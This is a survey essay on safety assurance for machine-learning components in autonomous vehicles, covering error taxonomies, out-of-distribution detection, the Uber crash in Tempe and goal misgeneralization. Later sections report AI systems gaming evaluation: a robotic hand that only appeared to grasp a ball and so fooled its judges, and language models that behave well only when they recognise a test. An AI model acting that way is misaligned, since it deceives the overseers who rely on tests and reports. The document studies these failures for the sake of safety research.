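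In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed how researchers specify what a learned component must do. They found little work that derives requirements systematically and links them to the safety of the whole system. They also note that AMLAS, whose development Hawkins led, gives no detailed guidance on how to write clear requirements or judge whether they are good enough.

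Some obstacles to assurance come from the concepts themselves. Since nobody can fully specify "pedestrian", Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specifications, with monitoring during operation to cover what the specifications leave out. They concede that it is hard to say how much specification is enough. Labellers don't apply fixed concepts either. In one experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. A requirement that all labels be correct therefore depends on a stable standard that labellers may not have.

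Robustness has no agreed definition. One proposal in the survey is that a network should recognise an object in a distorted image if a human driver can. Words such as "sufficient" also need a standard to be measured against, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that provides one. It lists the concepts that matter in a domain and checks which of them a data set lacks.

They found few practical solutions for traceability. They suggest *satisfaction arguments*, written reasons why meeting a detailed requirement is enough to meet the broader one above it. The calculation for the "No Entry" sign could serve as one, because it contains an assumption that an assessor can challenge. SMIRK's 93% comes with test results but no such reasoning.

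Engineers have used AMLAS for systems including ones that recommend sepsis treatment and raise wildfire alerts. During deployment of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that the designers had not identified. The system could classify a case correctly but mark too little on its map of the tissue. The team went back to its hazard analysis, as AMLAS requires. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" from such studies, mostly for models that learn from labelled examples. Engineers can complete the process, but this doesn't show that it makes their systems safer.

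### The same scheme applied to a language model

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for traditional models such as image classifiers, not for large language models. The first difficulty in applying it to language models is the data. If a developer trains a model on ten trillion words, mostly from the web, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to inspect them. Software can still count languages and remove duplicates, so balance can be partly checked with statistics. Relevance and completeness lose most of their meaning because both compare the data with an intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

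Ashmore's four sets of inputs are also hard to separate for a chatbot. A car's camera will never record most patterns of pixels, but a chatbot's users may type anything, so its operational domain is nearly as large as its input domain. An attacker's message may also look like any other message.

Preference training changes what accurate data are. Developers show people pairs of answers and fit a reward model to their choices. If $r$ is the model's score for an answer, the estimated probability of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

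$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A box around a pedestrian is either in the right place or not, but a preference can be recorded accurately even if the person preferred a persuasive falsehood. The loss function is also harder to correct than the car maker's. The car maker could give close pedestrians more weight, but nobody can write down weights for everything people want from a general-purpose assistant.

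Customers who fine-tune a model continue its training after the developer has finished verification, which disrupts the order of the stages. Reusability was a minor desideratum in 2019, valued mainly for saving computing time, but it is now a main reason for building such models. As Ashmore and colleagues warned, safety evidence carries over only if its assumptions hold in the new setting, and a reused model can bring its faults with it. But the customer usually can't inspect the original data, and the developer may not know the new use, so neither can check all the assumptions. Updates cause a similar problem, because a developer who replaces a model on its servers without notice puts its customers in the position of the car maker with the new camera.

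Capabilities that developers discover only after training are even harder for AMLAS to handle, because it derives requirements from a component's known role. It does tell engineers to write new requirements when a model shows hazardous behaviour that they couldn't have identified at the system level, but somebody has to notice the behaviour first. A language model, unlike a pedestrian detector, may turn out to be good at writing malware, so engineers have no fixed list of functions to verify comprehensively. Developers instead identify hazards after training by testing the model for dangerous abilities.

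The other desiderata are clearest when the model is used for a specific purpose. A hospital that summarises patient records with a language model can decide which omissions would be dangerous, test the model on records from elsewhere and have a clinician check each summary. It can then assess whether the model is performant, robust and fit for purpose, whether the tests are relevant and comprehensible, and whether it can tolerate the remaining errors. Interpretability matters for both specific uses and general-purpose models, but explanations of a general-purpose model would have to cover far more than single decisions.

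Alignment surveys cover some of the same topics. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, count the search for unexpected capabilities as part of monitoring. But alignment has no counterpart among Ashmore's 14 desiderata, which cover a model's performance but not its goals. This omission does little harm for a pedestrian detector, but it could undermine the verification of a more capable model. Engineers assume that a model which behaves well on representative tests will behave the same way on similar inputs in use. Alignment researchers worry that a model might recognise a test and behave well only there, so that even an independent and varied test set would give misleading results.

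Researchers study how people can supervise work they cannot judge unaided, and how auditors can find a model's hidden objectives, as substitutes for complete data and comprehensive tests. An assessor can't yet check the results of this research as easily as she can count the night images in a dataset.

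## Three types of prediction error and the defences against them

Whereas Ashmore and colleagues organise safety evidence by stage of development, Mohseni and colleagues start with three types of prediction error that a finished model can make. They then group machine-learning techniques by the engineering strategy each one serves.

### Generalization, distributional and adversarial error

Let $h$ be the trained model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. *Generalization error* is the probability that the model is wrong on an input drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

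$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x) \neq y].$$

In driving, an example is a detector that misses a pedestrian in ordinary daylight traffic, which is common in its training data. Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$ exactly, so developers estimate $R(h)$ from test data. If the model gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong, the estimate is 2%. The true value is probably within 0.3 percentage points of that, provided the images are independent samples of the traffic the car will meet.

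An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), uses "generalization error" differently, for the gap between a model's error in training and its error in testing. A model that is wrong 10% of the time in both has no generalization error in that sense, but has a generalization error of 10% in the later paper's sense.

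*Distributional error* is the increase in $R(h)$ when the distribution of the data in use, $p_T$, differs from the training distribution, $p_S$. Since $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$, either the input distribution $p(x)$ can change while $p(y|x)$ stays the same, or the label distribution $p(y)$ can change while $p(x|y)$ stays the same.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not:

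$$p_S(x) \neq p_T(x), \qquad p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

Under *label shift*, some classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before:

$$p_S(y) \neq p_T(y), \qquad p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y).$$

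This happens when a car moves from a city to a region with few pedestrians.

An *out-of-distribution input* has nothing meaningful in common with the training data. Its correct label $y$ is usually not in $\mathcal{Y}_S$, the set of training labels, so the model cannot give it. An example is a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe.

*Adversarial error* results from changes that an attacker makes on purpose. For changes $\delta$ up to a size $\epsilon$, its probability is

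$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,h(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\,\big].$$

A sticker that makes a network miss a stop sign is an example from driving, although the sticker changes a small part of the image a lot, and the formula is usually applied to slight changes across the whole image.

### Label shift where pedestrians are rare

Suppose a detector flags 95% of scenes that contain a pedestrian and 1% of those that don't. One scene in ten contains a pedestrian in the city where its makers tested it, compared with one in a hundred in the countryside.

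| Per 10,000 scenes | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a pedestrian | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pedestrians detected | 950 | 95 |
| Pedestrians missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 91% | 49% |
| Overall error rate | 1.40% | 1.04% |

With a hit rate $t$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of scenes with pedestrians, the share of correct alarms is

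$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If the car brakes at every alarm, about half of its braking in the countryside is unnecessary. The overall error rate still falls when the car moves there, because the detector makes fewer mistakes on empty scenes than on scenes with pedestrians. Mohseni and colleagues define distributional error as an increase in the error rate, so by their definition the move causes none, even though the unnecessary braking risks rear-end collisions.

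Engineers who know the new frequency can correct for it. Suppose the network reports a well-founded 90% probability of a pedestrian, which is odds of 9:1. If the odds before looking at the image have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, the corrected odds are 9:11, or a probability of 45%. Whether the car should still brake at 45% depends on the consequences of each mistake, and missing a pedestrian is no less deadly when pedestrians are rarer.

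### Four strategies from older engineering

Mohseni and colleagues organise the defences by building on Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge, which can leave the probabilities unknown. Ordinary training minimises average error on the available data, so it addresses risk but neglects epistemic uncertainty. Varshney takes four strategies from earlier research on engineering safety and finds a machine-learning version of each.

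| Strategy | Engineering example | Varshney's version for machine learning | Techniques in Mohseni and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; no inputs that are unrelated to the cause | Transparency, specification, formal verification |
| Safety margins | A structure stronger than its expected load requires | Training for the worst plausible conditions | Robust networks, robust training, more varied data |
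| Safe fail | A fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | A model that declines to answer when unsure | Uncertainty estimation, detection of unfamiliar inputs and attacks |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, warning signs | Careful user interfaces, open code and data | Interaction design, outside the main taxonomy |

The version of safety margins has a mathematical form. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown conditions of use, $R(h,\theta)$ for a model's error in those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest error that any model could achieve there. Developers then look for the model with the smallest worst-case shortfall,

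$$\max_\theta\,\big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big).$$

Suppose the lowest achievable error is 1% in clear weather and 5% in fog. Model A is wrong in 1% of clear scenes and 15% of foggy ones, and model B is wrong in 3% and 7%. If 90% of the test scenes are clear, A has the lower average error, 2.4% against 3.4%. But A's error in fog is 10 percentage points above the lowest achievable, while B's is 2 points above it in either condition, so a designer who doesn't know how often the car will meet fog would choose B.

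In the 2020 paper, Mohseni and colleagues use "safety margin" for the difference between a model's performance in training and on the road. A larger margin in this sense is worse, whereas the term usually means spare capacity, such as the extra strength of a bridge. The later survey drops the term and calls the strategy "enhancing performance and robustness".

Mohseni and colleagues consider provably error-free networks an open problem and recommend a mixture of strategies. One reason is that robustness to one kind of shift often doesn't extend to others. They cite research in which the training methods that worked best against one kind made networks less robust to others.

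### Estimating uncertainty while the car drives

For a system to fail safely, something has to detect that a prediction may be wrong. The obvious candidate is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each label $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1, using the *softmax* function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. At that setting, if "pedestrian" scores 4 and "background" scores 0, the network's confidence in "pedestrian" is 98%. With $T = 2$, it drops to 88%. The predicted label stays the same because raising $T$ does not change the order of the scores. Networks tend to be overconfident, so developers often raise $T$ until the confidence matches the network's accuracy on test data.

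This correction may fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a ReLU network, the scores eventually change linearly as an input moves away from the training data. The gap between the two scores can therefore grow from 4 to 40, and the confidence approaches 100% even though the network has seen nothing similar. Varshney warns more generally that where there are no training examples, the boundary between two labels depends on the model's built-in assumptions, so an input's distance from it is a poor measure of confidence.

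Better methods compare several predictions for the same input. Suppose five separately trained networks estimate the probability that an image shows a pedestrian, and their answers are 95%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Their disagreement suggests that they lack relevant training data, which is *epistemic* uncertainty. If all five give about 50% for a blurred image, the image is probably ambiguous. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more training data may not remove it.

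Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train. It runs a single network many times, switching off random neurons each time, so it still takes a lot of computation in use. Mohseni and colleagues' 2020 paper describes applying it to a steering network, which needed 128 runs per image, or 1,280 runs a second at ten images a second.

The system can decline to use its least certain predictions. If a detector makes 20 errors in 1,000 images, and the 100 least certain images contain 15 of them, the error rate on the other 900 falls from 2% to about 0.6%. But the car still has to respond to the 100 uncertain images. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that handing control to a person works only if there is enough time. When a system has milliseconds to react, it needs something like a dead man's switch that brings it to a reasonable stop.

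### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* checks whether an input resembles the training data at all. Mohseni and colleagues describe three approaches.

Distance-based methods take the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that the network computes from an image and compare it with the average $\mu$ for the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu)},$$

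where $\Sigma$ records how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. A difference of 5 is suspicious in a number with a standard deviation of 1, but unremarkable in one with a standard deviation of 10.

Classification-based methods use the network's outputs. The simplest method flags any image whose highest softmax probability is low. Some developers also train the network on unrelated images so that it learns to give them low confidence or assign them to a "reject" class.

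Density-based methods model what normal inputs look like. For example, Borg and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on normal images, it should reconstruct similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction triggers a warning.

Hodge and colleagues call detectors built into the main model "filters" and separate detectors "wrappers". Filters need less computation, but their performance depends closely on the main model's, whereas wrappers can make a more independent judgement.

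"Out of distribution" has two meanings that engineers need to keep apart. The Chinese sign lies outside the European car's operational design domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign from the few training images available. A location check would catch the first problem but not the second. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough examples, because of how its developers set up the training. Such a sign resembles the training data, so a detector that looks only for unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag it.

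### What recent tests measure

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) illustrates how researchers test detectors for driving. The training images are street scenes with objects from another data set pasted in at random. Of the five test benchmarks, three focus on things like animals and unusual vehicles, and two on small obstacles such as boxes and debris. One of the main measures is the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to find 95% of the unfamiliar pixels.

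Even an excellent score of this kind could be inadequate on the road. Suppose a detector that works on whole images finds 95% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags only 1% of normal images. If one image in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar object, a million images will produce 95 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of the warnings are correct. At ten images a second, the car gets a false warning every ten seconds on average, which is too often for it to stop each time. Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row, but the car then reacts later.

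Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect in the cases that matter most. Mohseni and colleagues report that detectors perform much worse on unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 detection methods in which errors in the training labels clearly reduced performance. Many of the methods could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) finds relatively little research on detection with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and no dedicated benchmark. Current tests therefore support using these detectors as one layer of protection, but not relying on them to catch nearly every unfamiliar hazard.

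### The car industry's own classifications

Carmakers classify these problems by cause and effect. In ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, a *triggering condition* activates a *functional insufficiency*, which leads to an *output insufficiency* and possibly to hazardous behaviour. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unfamiliar sign that tells drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires a stop, the car still stops and the error does no harm.

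Mohseni and colleagues' taxonomy ends with the model's output, so it does not separate these two outcomes. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that two newer standards emphasise the connection between model errors and vehicle failures: ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. They also cite a study in which some successful attacks on a network had no effect on the vehicle, largely because the attackers had ignored physical details such as the vehicle's steering rate and the position of its sensors.

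*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), published by the car supplier Bosch, gives a more detailed list of nine concerns about perception networks. Four of them broadly match Mohseni's types of error: unrepresentative data, changes in the world over time, unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, and brittleness under small changes. A fifth, unreliable confidence, weakens the defences at run time.

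The other four concern the evidence about a network: nobody can follow how it reaches its answers, test data may overlap with training data, labels may be poor, and performance measures may ignore safety. For example, if developers put neighbouring frames from one drive into both the training and test sets, the measured error will be too low. Such problems do not fit into a taxonomy of prediction errors, although they can hide all the other problems.

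Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, later expanded the list to 14 concerns in four groups, so that different teams could take responsibility for them. They sort the concerns by cause because the same wrong output may need different remedies. A network could miss a stop sign because the sign has a sticker on it or because the training data contained no similar sign, and more training images of signs might solve only the second problem. Abrecht and colleagues say the list influenced ISO/PAS 8800.

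### The Uber crash in Tempe

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The crash shows how much of an accident the three types of error can explain. The NTSB, the US transport safety agency, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
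|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |

The wrong classifications are prediction errors, but their type depends on Uber's training data. If the data included many people pushing bicycles at night, they were generalization errors. If the data showed such people only by day, the errors came from covariate shift, and if it never showed them, the scene was arguably out of distribution. The car was on its approved route and Uber allowed testing at night, so a check on the operational design domain would not have stopped the car.

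The way the software handled changes in classification also contributed to the crash. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it repeatedly treated a woman crossing the road as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

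By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in time despite the wrong label if it had predicted her path correctly and started braking at once. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 49 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

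The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when this period began. If, after that second, braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car only gradually.

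Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking and reduced the operators in the car from two to one. In Varshney's terms, the company had removed much of the car's ability to fail safely and relied on a procedural safeguard, an operator watching the road. The operator was streaming a television show, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

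The car's records showed no sensor or system failure, which makes the crash a clear example of the hazards ISO 21448 addresses. After the crash, Uber made two software changes that do not require a more accurate classifier. The updated software keeps an object's tracking history when the label changes, and it brakes hard even if braking can only reduce the severity of a collision.

### When the objective is wrong

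Uber's suppression rule worked as its designers intended, preventing violent reactions to false alarms, but the objective was flawed. None of Mohseni's three types of error covers a flawed objective, because each is a disagreement with a correct label.

The same problem can arise in a learned component. Suppose developers train a planner with a cost of 1 for braking hard and a cost of $C$ for hitting somebody, and that braking always prevents the collision. If the probability of a collision without braking is $q$, the planner minimises its expected cost by braking only when

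$$qC > 1.$$

With $C = 10$, the car drives on when there is a 9% chance of hitting somebody. All three types of error may be zero, because its estimate of that chance, $q$, may be perfect in all weathers and under every attack. An uncertainty monitor wouldn't help, because the scene is familiar and the estimate is correct. Somebody has to notice that 10 is too low before they can raise $C$ to 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%.

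Mohseni and colleagues come closest to this problem when they discuss design specification and warn of a mismatch between "designer objectives" and "what the model actually learned". They suggest specifying the training data more carefully and dividing a task among smaller models. For systems that act on their own, they also suggest adding safety terms to the training objective and testing in simulation. But they don't include the mismatch among their types of error or propose a way to measure it.

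Abrecht and colleagues are more explicit, listing misalignment between what developers intend, what they specify and what they build as one of their 14 concerns. A penalty of 10 for hitting somebody is an example of a gap between intention and specification. The finished network can also differ from what developers intended, because two networks may perform equally well on their training objectives and have completely different weaknesses.

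Abrecht and colleagues limit their list to perception networks whose outputs do not affect their later inputs. Such a network has a comparatively simple objective, since it only has to identify what is there. A network that chooses actions can go wrong in another way, even if its developers set every penalty correctly. It may learn a different aim that produces the same behaviour in training, then pursue that aim competently in new conditions. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

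## Distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

If a network has learned an unintended goal, this usually becomes apparent only when conditions change, which is also when engineers expect distributional error. Researchers studying goal misgeneralization and engineers studying distribution shift may therefore be describing the same failure under different names. If so, engineers already have methods for dealing with it.

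### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

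Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained system, or *agent*, still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent's score makes the coin seem more important to its behavior than it was, because a player who keeps running right hits many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, their agent's average reward hardly changed.

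Both "move right" and "go to the wall" would explain this behaviour. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The network's *critic*, which estimates future reward, had learned something else, as its estimate peaked just before the wall and a visible coin made no clear difference to it.

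Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, which largely solved the problem.

### Two definitions

For Langosco and colleagues, *goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue a different reward. They make "appears" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as a "device" that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and, on average,

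$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

They tested this on a small grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. But they generated these paths by rule, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Their conclusion about CoinRun is therefore based on observing the agent and on experiments like the permeable wall.

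Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization applies to any learned system, whether or not it contains a goal. A model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in new conditions, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. For example, Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked sums, each with exactly two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

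One of their agents shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of competence. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow a partner that visited them in that order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, it followed the partner skilfully, lost reward at each stop, and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly.

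Both definitions describe a situation in which two objectives, the intended $R$ and a proxy $R'$, agree on every situation $s$ in training but not on every situation in use:

$$R(s) = R'(s) \text{ for all } s \text{ in training}, \qquad R(s) \neq R'(s) \text{ for some } s \text{ in use}.$$

When training is ambiguous between two goals, the reward cannot favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states as a general lemma that such training may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily, and partly on chance.

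Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns a traveller's tastes from past bookings. Suppose her real score for a flight is $-c - 5s - 3n$, where $c$ is the cost, $s$ the number of stops and $n$ is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, but the assistant has learned $c - 5s + 2n$.

| Flight | Real score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
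| Rejected: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New offer: non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New offer: non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both formulas predict her past choice because she took the only non-stop flight. When there are two non-stop flights, the assistant books the expensive night flight.

### The reduction argument

An engineer could argue that none of this needs a new name:

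1. The inputs in use differ from those in training, while the right response to each input stays the same.
2. This is covariate shift.
3. Engineers have methods for detecting covariate shift and training for it.
4. Those methods therefore cover goal misgeneralization.

Alignment researchers accept part of this. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) go further and find that some kinds of shift and some safety problems can be "formally reduced to each other". However, those safety problems are security, fairness, trustworthiness and broad access to AI, so the reductions don't cover a system's goals.

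The first two steps hold for CoinRun. Moving the coin changes the pictures but not the right move for any given picture. In general, the second half of step 1 is hard to check. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call the assumption behind covariate shift "very strong" and "untestable", and warn that it could lead to silent failures.

Step 3 is the weak one. A standard remedy gives each training example $x$ the weight

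$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{training}}(x)},$$

so that situations common in use count for more. If levels with a coin in the middle make up 1% of training and 50% of use, each of them counts 50 times. In the original CoinRun training they made up 0%, so there was nothing to weight. Another remedy looks for features whose relation to the right answer is the same in several training environments. It would reject "the end of the level" if the coin were sometimes elsewhere, but if the coin is always at the end, both features pass. These methods work only after somebody has collected data that separate the two goals, and for that they must first have noticed the ambiguity.

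### Four cases

| Case | Would an input monitor fire? | Does behaviour stay competent? | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog blinds a camera | Yes, if fog was rare in training | No | Yes, while the pedestrian is still visible |
| The coin moves | Perhaps, but a monitor inside the agent may fire too late | Yes | Yes, if the data separate the coin from the end of the level |
| The reward is badly specified | No, because nothing has changed | Yes | No, until somebody corrects the reward |
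| A model recognises tests | Not reliably | Yes | Not if the model recognises the new data as training |

The engineering methods fit the fog case best. The detector fails without pursuing a different goal, and training it on foggy images improves it. If the fog hides a pedestrian completely, the car needs radar or a lower speed. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe a similar loss of competence in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, where the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. They add that the official causes included the driver's over-reliance on the system, which no classification of model errors would reveal.

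Armstrong and colleagues cite the Uber crash in Tempe as a case of a system learning a proxy goal. The car's records fit a loss of competence better, because its software kept losing track of the path of the woman it hit. Nothing suggests that it was skilfully pursuing another aim.

Whether a monitor detects the moved coin depends on what it examines. A separate detector that looks at the whole picture might notice a coin in an unusual place, even though coins and platforms are familiar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. This improved its performance, but when requests were based on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all.

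Monitors that watch a network's neurons may miss goal misgeneralization. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that warns when an input activates a pattern of neurons not seen in training. On traffic signs without distribution shift, it gave a warning for 4.58% of inputs, and the network had misclassified more than half of those. Such a monitor is useful for catching ordinary errors, but a network trained to collect a coin may not represent the coin at all, and then it may show a familiar pattern wherever the coin is.

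Armstrong and colleagues used new data differently. Their company's proprietary algorithm processed test levels without any reward and produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person chose between them, and after further training the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. That single choice was enough to identify the intended goal, but only because the algorithm had already narrowed the options to two.

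A badly specified reward can cause failures without any distribution shift. *AI Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the human judges approved. Ji and colleagues discuss this under goal misgeneralization, but a simple test from Langosco and colleagues suggests that the reward was at fault. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the training reward, whereas one that exploits a bad reward scores well, as the hand did. More judgements from the same camera would have reinforced the trick, but a second camera might have exposed it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can also have both problems, if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and it then generalizes badly.

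The last case is a model that behaves well only when it classifies its input as a test. This counts as a distribution shift because the model could not tell tests from real use unless the inputs differed. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) cite extensive evidence that leading language models can make this distinction. They also built a small model to show how training can make such a problem worse.

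Barzdukas and colleagues first taught a model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model learned to play each about half the time. They then rewarded it for correct answers on A questions only. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels.

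A simplified model explains the result. If the system plays character $i$ with probability $w_i$ and that character earns an average reward $r_i$ in training, training pushes the character up or down in proportion to

$$w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big).$$

On A questions Bob earns nothing, so Alice takes over. What either character would do on B questions appears nowhere in the formula.

Retraining on fresh data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another version, the tasks carried dates. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on tasks from 2026 didn't improve it on tasks from 2027. A developer who updated such a model every year would always be a year behind. Barzdukas and colleagues designed these failures, so their experiments show that such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are.

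Three of the four cases therefore involve a shift, as the reduction argument claims, but only fog responds well to the usual treatment. Making a system more capable can even be harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers a system that plans with a faulty internal measure of reward. If it gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it pursues the wrong aim more effectively. Still, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a planner that learns to reject unreachable targets will reduce both kinds of failure.

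### Where the surveys put the problem

Huang and colleagues treat distributional shift as one of eleven future challenges. They want run-time monitors to catch unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. They acknowledge that most of the research they survey concerns image classifiers. Goal misgeneralization is easiest to see in reinforcement learning systems. Huang and colleagues note that these systems are harder to analyse because their objectives depend on rewards over many steps, so engineers have to consider whole sequences of observations.

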